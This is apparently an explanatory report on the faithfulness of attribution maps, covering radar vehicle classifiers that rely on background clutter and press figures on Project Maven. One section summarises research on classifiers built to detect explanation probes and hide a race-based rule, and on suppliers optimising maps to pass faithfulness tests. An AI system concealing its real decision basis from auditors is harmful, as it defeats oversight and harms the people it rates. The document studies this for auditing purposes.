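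Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the model's layers were randomised. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient method that sets negative values to zero as it works back through the layers, produced almost the same map however many layers were randomised. Its maps are sharper and more attractive than plain gradient maps, and they closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sudden changes in brightness without using a classifier. An edge detector would also outline the launch tube neatly, and an analyst could easily mistake that outline for an explanation.

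After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of a model's layers, the integrated gradients map still showed the shape of a bird. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the photograph's shapes remain visible even when the gradients are meaningless. The signs of the scores became scrambled almost at once, but a display that shows only the size of each score would hide this.

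Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accepted the requirement but objected to the choice of images. When a picture contains a single centred object, even a random network may respond more to the object than to the empty background, so a correct map could look the same before and after randomisation. They therefore built tasks with a known answer, including one in which each image paired a photograph that determined the label, such as an espresso, with an irrelevant one, such as a baboon. In the examples they show, plain gradients and Guided Backprop each highlighted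 only the espresso when the network was trained, and both photographs when it was untrained.

The test's scoring is also flawed. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that random speckle scores close to the best possible result on the usual measure of similarity between maps, because two sets of speckle have nothing in common. They also pointed out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. When they tested maps by covering parts of the image with a blurred copy, Guided Backprop clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of the ranking under randomisation.

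*GeoXplain* (2026) applied the test to the weather model Aurora and drew a more modest conclusion. Maps from integrated gradients became nearly constant once all the weights were random. The paper treats this change as necessary for a trustworthy map but not sufficient, which seems right. A program that reversed every ranking, giving the least important pixel the highest score, would also pass the test, because its maps would depend on the weights too.

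### Deleting and inserting pixels

A more direct test ranks the pixels by score, removes them from the top down and records how fast the output falls. With $f$ for the label's probability and $Q$ for the shares of pixels to remove, the deletion score is

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} f(x \text{ without its top-ranked share } q).$$

A low value is good because removing important pixels should lower the probability quickly. The insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the top-ranked pixels first, so a high value is good.

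Both tests run the classifier on images unlike any in its training data, so a drop in the launcher score may come from the grey rectangle rather than from the missing tube. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they deleted 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs at random, a network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.5%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information a network needs. The original network had failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

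The effect also depends on the pattern of the damage, which may explain an odd result in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025). Zhang and McMillan ran both tests on 3,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the results for VGG16, an older image network.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 |
| Plain gradients | 0.210 | 0.076 |
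| Integrated gradients | 0.098 | 0.039 |

Integrated gradients had the best deletion score of all the methods compared and the worst insertion score. This is probably because its highest scores fall on scattered pixels. Removing them speckles the whole photograph, which quickly disrupts the network's output, while adding them to a black image produces nothing the network can recognise. A supplier could therefore truthfully report that integrated gradients came first on a standard test of faithfulness, while a competitor could cite the other test to report that it came last.

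### Retraining without the top-ranked pixels

Hooker and colleagues tried to use retraining to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of damaging the image. Their method, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then trains new networks from scratch. Because the new networks are trained on damaged images, a fall in accuracy should mean that the missing pixels held information.

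The first test used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. It ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones at the top, and removed them from the top down. Without retraining, the model's accuracy fell quickly as the useless features were removed, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features (75% of the total) were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

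Plain gradients, Guided Backprop and integrated gradients all did worse than a random ranking of the pixels on three large collections of photographs, and no better than an edge filter. Two methods that score the pixels in 15 noisy copies of each image did far better than random. One averages the squared scores across the copies, and the other takes the variance of the scores. Averaging the scores without squaring them did not help.

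The main weakness of ROAR is that it measures the accuracy of a retrained network, which is different from the network the map explains. Suppose a classifier identifies launchers by the tube alone, although the wheels would work equally well. A faithful map highlights the tube. When the tubes are removed from the images, the retrained network learns to use the wheels and accuracy stays high, so the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features cause this problem and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy as more pixels are removed.

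ROAR also favours blurry maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing half of each photograph of a bird without looking at any model. After random deletion of single pixels, a retrained network was right 71% of the time. After deletion of one random rectangle, it was right 28% of the time. They then blurred finished attribution maps. Blurring cannot add information about the model, by a theorem known as the data processing inequality:

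$$I(Z;\, k(A) \mid X) \le I(Z;\, A \mid X).$$

Here $A$ is the map, $k(A)$ is the blurred map, $X$ is the image, $Z$ is the model together with the attribution method, and $I$ measures how much information one quantity contains about another. Yet blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a later version designed to remove such distortions.

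*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports an earlier experiment that fits this. When pixels were removed according to integrated gradients, retrained networks kept their accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. They lost it much sooner with Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth. The paper's own method matched Grad-CAM once its maps were smoothed. The poor results for integrated gradients in Hooker and colleagues' study may therefore be partly due to its speckled maps, so a ROAR ranking cannot settle whether those maps are faithful.

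### Criteria that prefer opposite explanations

Better experiments would not remove all the conflict between tests. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a different explanation of the same output can score best on each of three common criteria, even when every measurement is exact.

Infidelity compares the scores with the effects of changes to the input. With $\phi$ for the scores, $I$ for a change to the features and $s$ for the model's output, it is the average squared error

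$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Sufficiency is how much the output drops when only the top-ranked features are kept, and comprehensiveness is how much it drops when those features are removed. A good attribution has a small drop for sufficiency and a large one for comprehensiveness.

The example has four features, A to D, which could be patches of an image. The output is scaled so that the complete input gives 1.00. Removing A alone lowers the output by 0.60, B alone by 0.15, C alone by 0.10 and D alone by 0.05. The table compares three explanations.

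| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B and C | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| C and D | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

The first explanation gives the exact effect of removing each patch, so its infidelity is zero. But A has little effect unless C or D is also visible. With only A and B visible, the output is 0.05. Removing C and D together therefore lowers the output sharply, although removing either one alone does little.

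This example is constructed, and Shanklin and colleagues did not measure how often such reversals occur in trained models. The opposite results for integrated gradients on insertion and deletion suggest that they do occur there. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, because a list of scores can be read as a prediction about the effects of single changes, as a set of features sufficient for the output, or as a set necessary for it. A contract that requires "faithful" explanations would let the supplier choose the reading under which its product does best.

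### Disagreement between methods

Attribution methods also often disagree about the same output. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared six methods on four tasks. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between two explanations of one output was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means that both methods put the features in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

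Some of this disagreement is legitimate, since occlusion and Shapley values measure different things and can both be computed correctly. But if a log stores only one map, the reader cannot tell whether another respectable method would have highlighted the gravel instead of the tube. Running several methods and trusting what they agree on does not resolve the problem, because agreement is also weak evidence of what caused the output.

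### Comparing scores with interventions inside a model

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compares attribution scores with the effects of changing features inside GPT-2 Small, an early and very small OpenAI language model. Changing internal features leaves the input text intact, but the altered activations can themselves be unnatural.

They got the features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features (32,768 in this case), only a few of which are active at once. They ran sentences from film reviews through GPT-2 and trained a probe to predict from these features whether a review was positive. SHAP then gave each feature a score for its contribution to the probe's output. They also increased the activation of each of 116 features that were active reasonably often and measured how far this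 shifted GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

The rank correlation between the size of a feature's SHAP score and the size of its measured effect was 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network. A correlation of 0.26 means one ranking accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the other. The correlations for the direction of the effect were −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero, so a positive SHAP score did not help predict whether a feature pushed GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful".

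In the neural-network probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than any of them correlated with the measured effects. An auditor who ran all three could mistake their general agreement for confirmation that the scores were right.

The result is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks, for two reasons. First, the SHAP scores described the probe, while the interventions measured effects in GPT-2, so SHAP could have described the probe perfectly and still failed here if GPT-2 uses the features differently. Second, the scores were averaged. For the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average activation in the test sentences and in a reference sample of 100 sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so the sign of that difference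 is largely due to chance, and it can flip the sign of the score. The probe's raw weights, which do not involve this difference, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects.

A log would normally store scores for a single case rather than averages over thousands. Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested single-case SHAP scores. Among the features active in a given sentence, these did better than the averages on direction, but the correlations were only 0.14 and 0.09. All these figures come from one small model and one task.

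They also edited sentences so that they knew which change had caused the shift in sentiment. When they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP was fairly good at identifying the features whose activation had changed (AUROC 0.79). When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, SHAP was close to chance (0.52). If the same holds for images, an attribution map might highlight the tube that led to a launcher label but not show that the label also depended on the absence of a red cross.

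### The same output by another route

Zhang and McMillan found that a map can pass the insertion test without reflecting the computation that produced the original label. They wrote a program that searched for the map with the highest possible insertion score. Its maps scored 0.729 on VGG16 and 0.849 on ResNet50, another image network, compared with 0.453 and 0.563 for Grad-CAM.

They then looked at the channels in the last block of layers, each of which holds the responses of one filter. For every photograph, they removed the channels that mattered most to the original label until its probability had halved. With the same channels removed, they repeated the insertion test and calculated the share of the score that survived:

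$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score without those channels}}{\text{insertion score with the full network}}.$$

The optimised maps kept 79% of their score on VGG16 and 82% on ResNet50, while maps from Grad-CAM and the other methods compared kept between 36% and 46%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen channels barely changed any of the scores. The search had found sets of pixels that led the network to the right label through channels that had contributed little to that label in the complete photograph.

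The same kind of search, applied to a black image, produced patterns that convolutional networks classified as the requested object in 93% to 100% of cases. The image contained no object, so a high output at an intermediate step is not by itself evidence of why the network labelled a real photograph as it did.

This failure concerns maps optimised for the test. Grad-CAM and similar methods did better, since their scores did depend on the original channels, though Zhang and McMillan say that their measure can only rank methods, not certify them. Their search also gave better results when they blocked steps that moved the network's activations away from their values on the original photograph. The share that survived fell to 36% and 42%, and the insertion scores, at 0.512 and 0.590, were still above Grad-CAM's. A buyer who makes the insertion score a condition of purchase takes a risk, because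 a supplier could then optimise maps to pass, as the unrestricted search did.

### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proved that for some questions, even a careful reading of the scores cannot help. The theorem applies to methods that are complete (also called additive) and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. It also assumes that the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

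A reader sees the scores and has to decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the input, for instance whether making slightly more of the tube visible would raise the launcher score or not. Whatever rule the reader follows,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

Sensitivity is the chance that the rule answers "yes" when the truth is "yes", and specificity is the chance that it answers "no" when the truth is "no". Each is calculated for the model in the class where it is lowest. Someone who ignored the scores and answered "yes" at random 70% of the time would have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which add up to 1.

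A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature is the visible share of the tube, and the output rises from 0.05 at a baseline share of 0 to 0.91 at the present share of 0.8. Completeness requires the score to equal the difference between the two outputs, 0.86, in every model that gives those outputs. One such model's output could still be rising at a share of 0.8, while another's peaked at 0.6 and is now falling. Both models get the same score, so nobody can use it to tell them apart. The proof for models with many features also relies on linearity.

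The theorem shows that such scores alone cannot guarantee, in general, that a reader can infer a neural network's behaviour near an input. It is a worst-case result, so it does not show that the scores mislead for most networks or most images. It also does not cover plain gradients, which are not complete, or models known to be simple, such as linear ones. A reader can still test a feature by changing it and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model repeatedly, which can work better than more complicated attribution methods.

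### Explanations built to mislead

So far the errors have been accidental. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that hid their real reasons on purpose. Many of the altered copies that LIME and SHAP feed to a model look unlike real data. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise them and combined it with two decision rules:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like an altered copy.} \end{cases}$$

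The rule $f$ determines the output for all real cases, while the harmless rule $\psi$ operates mostly when an explanation program is probing the model. In one experiment with American criminal-justice records, $f$ used only race, and $\psi$ used invented features unrelated to race. The invented features tended to appear in the explanations instead of race. The deception worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

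A supplier could use the same design to build a system that rates people by religion while its log lists only contacts and journeys. The supplier would have to control the model and know roughly how the buyer would generate explanations. An inspector with access to the code might find the detector. Even without the code, comparing real people who differ in religion but are otherwise alike could expose the rule, because $f$ handles real data.

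An outsider can also manipulate the attribution map by changing the input. Zhang and McMillan cite earlier attacks in which imperceptible changes to an image drastically altered the map while the label stayed the same.

The simplest way to deceive with an explanation is to leave out a reason, which takes no technical skill. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that truthfully tells a rejected applicant she would have got the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan. The bank also knows that the model would have approved her if she had been a man, but doesn't tell her. A faithfulness test that examines only the stated reasons would not catch the omission.

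### Finding errors and answering narrow questions

Attribution maps have nevertheless exposed serious faults in real classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier that seemed good at recognising horses. The maps highlighted a corner where many of the horse pictures carried a photographer's tag. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

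The intervention established the cause after the map suggested where to look. A map that highlighted the gravel under a launcher could prompt the same kind of test. But a map that neatly covers the vehicle is only weak evidence that the classifier ignores the gravel, because Guided Backprop and edge detectors tend to produce neat outlines anyway.

Grad-CAM has a better record than some other methods. Its maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights, its highlighted pixels mattered in the retraining test on small photographs, and its insertion scores depended on the channels behind the original label. The retraining result may partly reflect the smoothness of its maps, but smoothness does not explain the other two results. Together they are reasonable evidence that Grad-CAM responds to what a network has learned, though not that any particular map is right.

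The case for attribution is strongest when the question is narrow enough to have one correct answer. Shanklin and colleagues discuss the notices in which American lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons names the missed payments and the enquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice.

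The Shapley calculation is a defensible way to divide responsibility for the whole score, but the wrong way to help the applicant find the most consequential error in the file. Shanklin and colleagues also argue that the baseline should be an applicant who only just qualified, because the notice has to explain why the bank refused this person rather than approving them.

An investigator can be equally precise about the launcher classifier. Suppose the software shows every vehicle scoring at least 0.70, and the investigator asks whether this one would still have appeared on the screen if the image had shown ground in place of the tube. The investigator can replace the tube with realistic ground and run the classifier again, which answers the question for that replacement. Repeating the test with several other replacements would show whether the answer depends on which one is used.

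## What have tests of military target recognisers found?

Vehicle recognition in radar images is the best documented military case. Classifiers with near-perfect test results often recognised a vehicle partly by the ground around it. Researchers found this by hiding or replacing parts of the images and running the classifiers again. The classifiers were research models rather than fielded ones, but many of the images showed real tanks and armoured vehicles.

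### Radar images and their backgrounds

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images from microwave echoes, and it works at night and through cloud. An aircraft or satellite sends out pulses as it moves, and software combines the echoes from many points along its path, as if one very long antenna had received them. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points, because metal surfaces and corners reflect strongly, with a dark shadow behind it where no pulses reached. Radar engineers call the rest of the image, such as grass, soil and trees, clutter. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues note in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* that an untrained person cannot tell one vehicle from another in these images. Few readers of a log could therefore judge by eye whether a radar heat map makes sense.

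Much of the research uses MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public dataset from a US military programme of the 1990s. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, estimate that more than half of studies of target recognition in radar images still use it. The standard test has ten types of vehicle, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer, so a random guess is right 10% of the time. The radar pointed 17° below the horizontal for the training images and 15° below for the test images, so the two sets are very similar. Recent networks get about 99% of the test images right.

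Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* that the people who collected MSTAR often imaged all the vehicles of one type against the same background. Every scene is flat grassland, but the height, density and moisture of the vegetation affect the radar echoes. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how much brighter each type of vehicle was than its background. For the BTR-70, a personnel carrier, the difference was 9.3 decibels in the training images and 9.4 in the test images. For the ZSU-23-4, an anti-aircraft gun, it was 16.7 and 17.3. As with the launchers on gravel, a network could therefore use the relative brightness of the background to narrow down the type of vehicle, and doing so would raise its score on the standard test.

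### Hiding the vehicle and hiding the ground

Radar specialists have known about this for two decades. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, cites warnings by Schumacher and colleagues from 2004 and 2005. Zhou and colleagues later trained a network on MSTAR clutter alone, with no vehicle or shadow in the images, and Peng and colleagues report that it identified the vehicle type correctly more than 40% of the time. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time if Zhou's team used the standard ten types. The result shows that the clutter contains information about the vehicle type, but not that a network trained on complete images uses it.

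Belloni and colleagues tested a network trained on complete images. They blacked out the vehicle, the shadow, the clutter or any two of these in the test images, and did not retrain the network.

| Visible regions | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Vehicle, shadow and clutter | 98% |
| Vehicle and clutter | 65% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% |
| Vehicle only | 34% |
| Clutter only | 23% |
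| Shadow only | 16% |

Blacking out the clutter cut accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as far as blacking out the vehicle did (27%). Some of the drop may have occurred because the network had never seen images with regions missing. Belloni and colleagues raise this possibility about the shadow, which is already dark, so blacking it out changes the image less.

The averages hide large differences between vehicles. The network recognised 88% of the BRDM-2 scout cars with the vehicle hidden, but only 9% with the clutter hidden. For the ZSU-23-4, it got 99% right from the vehicle alone and 4% with the vehicle hidden. Accuracy for the ZIL truck was 97% with or without the truck in the picture. This could mean that the network relied entirely on the background, or, as Belloni and colleagues suggest, that it may answer "ZIL" when it is unsure and so get images of the truck with parts hidden right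 by accident.

Peng and colleagues ran a more realistic test, keeping the vehicle and its shadow but replacing the clutter with real clutter from other MSTAR images, recorded by the same sensor. Six networks had classified 96 to 98% of the original images correctly. With the new clutter, their accuracy fell by 48 to 73 percentage points, and the worst, ShuffleNetV2, fell from 96% to about 23%. Making the original clutter 3 decibels brighter or darker also lowered accuracy by 24 to 73 points. The vehicle was the same in every version, and black paint cannot explain these losses, although the joins between the vehicle and the new ground may have looked slightly unnatural.

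They also removed most of this weakness by changing how the networks were trained. They paired each training image with a copy whose clutter was blank or random noise, and penalised the network if its activations differed between the two. After this, swapping in real clutter lowered accuracy by at most 5 points. On the standard test, retraining changed accuracy by between +0.1 and −1.3 points. A buyer who compared the two versions of ResNet18 by standard accuracy would have chosen the original (98.4%), which relied on the grass, over the retrained version (97.1%).

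### Dividing the credit among three regions

Li and colleagues used Shapley values to measure how much the vehicle, the shadow and the clutter each contribute to the network's output. A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all orders of adding the features. Three regions have only eight combinations, so a program can run the network on all of them and calculate the values exactly, whereas SHAP needs sampling for thousands of pixels.

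Readers can repeat this calculation by hand from the table above, which gives the accuracy for seven of the eight combinations of vehicle, clutter and shadow. On the eighth, a completely black image, the recogniser should be right about 10% of the time. The Shapley values are then 41.5 percentage points for the vehicle, 33 for the clutter and 13.5 for the shadow, which add up to the 88-point difference between the black image (10%) and the full image (98%). An audit log could store all eight outputs for a single image, and a reader who distrusted the Shapley values could look at the outputs instead.

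Li and colleagues applied the method to the logit of the correct label in eight networks, filling hidden regions with faint noise. The clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50%. Four of the networks show the pattern:

| Network | Clutter | Vehicle | Shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27% | 53% | 20% | 97.2% |
| A-ConvNet | 36% | 45% | 20% | 95.7% |
| ResNet50 | 38% | 36% | 26% | 98.0% |
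| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 50% | 27% | 23% | 98.2% |

The most accurate network of the eight, ConvNeXt-Tiny, was also the one that relied most on clutter.

Li and colleagues tested what in the clutter mattered by adjusting its brightness, so that the ratio of vehicle to clutter brightness was the same for every vehicle type, and training the networks again. The clutter's share fell from 36% to 7% in A-ConvNet, the smallest network, so that network had mostly used the clutter's brightness. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, a larger network, the share fell only from 50% to 45%, apparently because the network could recognise the texture of the ground, which the adjustment left intact.

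They also measured interactions between regions, which Shapley values alone do not show. For two regions, the interaction is

$$v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first only}) - v(\text{second only}) + v(\text{neither}),$$

where $v$ is the output, and the calculation averages this over whether the third region is visible. For the two rules that flagged a site by vehicle shape and nearness to a base, this number is +1 if the rule requires both features and −1 if either is enough, although their Shapley values were identical. In A-ConvNet, the interaction between vehicle and clutter was strongly positive, so the two together raised the logit more than their separate effects would suggest.

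Region scores depend on what fills the hidden regions, and they don't show which part of a vehicle mattered. They also require an outline of the vehicle. The outlines for MSTAR come from 3D models of the known types, but Peng and colleagues point out that a user in the field is unlikely to have a precise outline before identifying the vehicle. The method is therefore easier to use in testing or an investigation than during an operation.

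Peng and colleagues also applied Shapley values to the confidence score. In the six ordinary networks, clutter contributed 24 to 44% of the score, about a third on average, and in two of them it contributed more than the vehicle did. After the special training, it contributed less than 10%. An analyst could not have told from a high score how much of it came from clutter.

Ordinary heat maps have led researchers to opposite conclusions about the same dataset. Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022), in *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP*, concluded that their network used only the vehicle, not the surrounding clutter, to classify MSTAR images. Heiligers and Huizing also used Grad-CAM on MSTAR, in 2018, and according to Shaya found that their network relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. Both findings could be right, since the teams studied different networks.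 Replacing the grass around the vehicles would have shown directly whether Panati and colleagues' network ignored it.

### A newer dataset

MSTAR is small and old, so the problem might have disappeared with better data. Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology published the ATRNet-STAR dataset in 2025. It has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene: city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. Its creators say it is more than ten times the size of MSTAR, though Shaya notes that they counted each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems.

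Shaya tested how much a modern network, ConvNeXt-Small, could learn from each part of the images in both datasets. Shaya trained one version on complete images, another on images with a square around the vehicle blacked out, and a third on only that square. Each version was tested on the same kind of image it was trained on, so any black areas in the test images had also appeared in training. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs.

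| Test | Complete image | Vehicle removed | Surroundings removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

For MSTAR, the 73.3% came from a frame of ground only 16 pixels wide around a black square. For ATRNet-STAR, Shaya also trained a network on only the position of the black square, in case vehicles of one type tended to be in the same part of the image. It was right 5.2% of the time, so position explains very little of the 63.3%. A more likely explanation is that the standard test divides the images at random. Pictures of one vehicle on one spot, taken from slightly different directions, can then end up in both the training and the test set, and a network can learn to recognise the spot.

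Like Zhou's experiment, this measures the information available in the background, not what a network trained on complete images uses. The tests in new scenes give better evidence of what such a network uses. Networks trained on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil had to recognise the same types of vehicle in cities, factories and woodland. The network trained on complete images got 96.8% right on held-out images of the familiar ground and 22.8% in the new scenes. The network given only the square around the vehicle scored 8 percentage points higher in the new scenes, so the wider background had been misleading the first network.

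Background explains only part of the drop, however. Even with the surroundings removed, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 30.8%. Liu and colleagues describe other causes: buildings and trees hide parts of a vehicle, and nearby trees add echoes. The removal was also incomplete. The square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle's bounding box about 45, so roughly two-thirds of the network's input was still ground and shadow.

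Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, which its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. On complete images it was about as accurate as ConvNeXt. With the vehicle removed, it was more accurate than ConvNeXt by 5.9 percentage points on MSTAR and 4.2 on ATRNet-STAR, so it was better at using the ground to identify the missing vehicle. In the new scenes it was right 16.8% of the time.

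### New viewing angles and gaps in the library

A radar image of a vehicle also changes with the depression angle, the angle at which the radar points down. Shaya trained networks on every selection from four angles (15°, 30°, 45° and 60°), always with 230 images per type of vehicle, and tested them at the angles left out. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away.

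Training on more angles did not help when the number of images stayed the same. A network trained only on images taken at 30° was right 71.0% of the time at 45°. When half of its training images came from 15° instead, its accuracy fell to 63.9%, because it had fewer images from the angle closest to the test. The result might be different with much more data at every angle. Accuracy also depends on the direction from which the radar views the vehicle. Liu and colleagues trained ten networks on a 60° range of directions, and the networks were right only 15 to 29% of the time on the rest of the circle.

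An armed force will probably have images of some vehicles from many angles and of others from only a few. Shaya simulated this by using training images of thirty vehicle types at two angles, including the test angle, and of ten types only at the other angle. The table compares accuracy on those ten types with the accuracy when no type had training images at the test angle.

| Training and test angle | No type has images at the test angle | Thirty other types do | Errors that named one of the thirty |
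|---|---|---|---|
| 30° and 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 84% |
| 15° and 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 96% |
| 15° and 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 98% |

If the errors had been random, 77% of them would have named one of the thirty. Adding images of other vehicles thus made the network worse at recognising the types it had not been trained on at 60°. It seems to have learned that any image that looked as if it was taken at 60° must show one of the types it had been trained on at that angle. It still identified those thirty types correctly 69 to 86% of the time, so an ordinary test at 60° could have made it look competent.

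Shaya describes these errors as "confident" identifications, but the experiment did not measure confidence scores. The network had no "unknown" option, so it had to pick one of 40 labels. Low scores might have revealed some of the errors. However, in Lehmann and colleagues' tests under simulated cloud, scores stayed high while accuracy fell sharply. Those tests used different networks and images, but they give some reason to doubt that a confidence threshold would have caught most of the errors.

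Shaya proposes a safeguard that doesn't depend on the confidence score. The operator knows the angle of each new image, so software can compare that angle with the angle of the nearest library image of each candidate type and refer the case to an analyst if the gap is large. If the log stored this gap, an investigator could see when the network had been working outside its library, whatever the confidence score was.

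### Maven in the field

No public test of this kind exists for a fielded system, so the evidence on Maven consists of press reports and a book. Maven's budget is classified, and the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project.

Reported accuracy figures for Project Maven's software vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. Kraus, drawing on Manson, writes that its early detections were wrong more than half the time. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that in tests Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the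 time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that it did worse outside deserts. These figures can't be read as a trend, because one may be the share of objects that the software found and another the share of its detections that were right, and a system can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

According to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, the models' success rates fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The software also performed poorly in Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, though no accuracy figure for either seems to be public. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a March 2026 interview (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that the Americans responded to these early problems in Ukraine by gathering more satellite images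 and having the models retrained overnight, using pictures of the long line of tanks heading for Kyiv.

The models' success rate may have dropped in the Philippines because they had relied on the background, or because they had looked only at people and the jungle hid parts of them. The success rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct. Similarly, the cause of the fall to 22.8% in the new radar scenes was unclear until Shaya removed the surroundings. None of the reports gives confidence scores, so it is unknown whether Maven's scores fell along with its accuracy.

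The MSTAR percentages therefore do not transfer to Maven or to any other classified system. The ground would help a network much less if the supplier had images of a vehicle in hundreds of places. But the error can arise the same way in those systems, because training reinforces anything that separates the labels, and images of an adversary's vehicles often come from only a few places and angles. For example, images of one convoy on one road could lead a network to associate tanks with that road, although there is no public evidence that this has happened.

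A force could check this without publishing anything. It could paste the same tanks into images of other roads, fields and car parks, run the classifier again, and see whether the labels and scores change.

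## Do a language model's written reasons report how it reached its answer?

The written reason in the launcher entry cannot have caused the label, because a language model wrote it after the classifier had finished. A reason also comes too late to affect the label when a language model chooses the label itself and an analyst then asks it why, because the model computes each token only from the text before it. Such reasons can still be accurate, as when a driver explains why they braked, but the model has to produce them separately from the label.

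Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A model might describe the chassis, compare the tube with known launchers, and rule out a crane before it writes "mobile launcher". Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It can affect the answer because it comes first. But the prompt alone may already have determined the answer, in which case the written reasoning had no effect on it.

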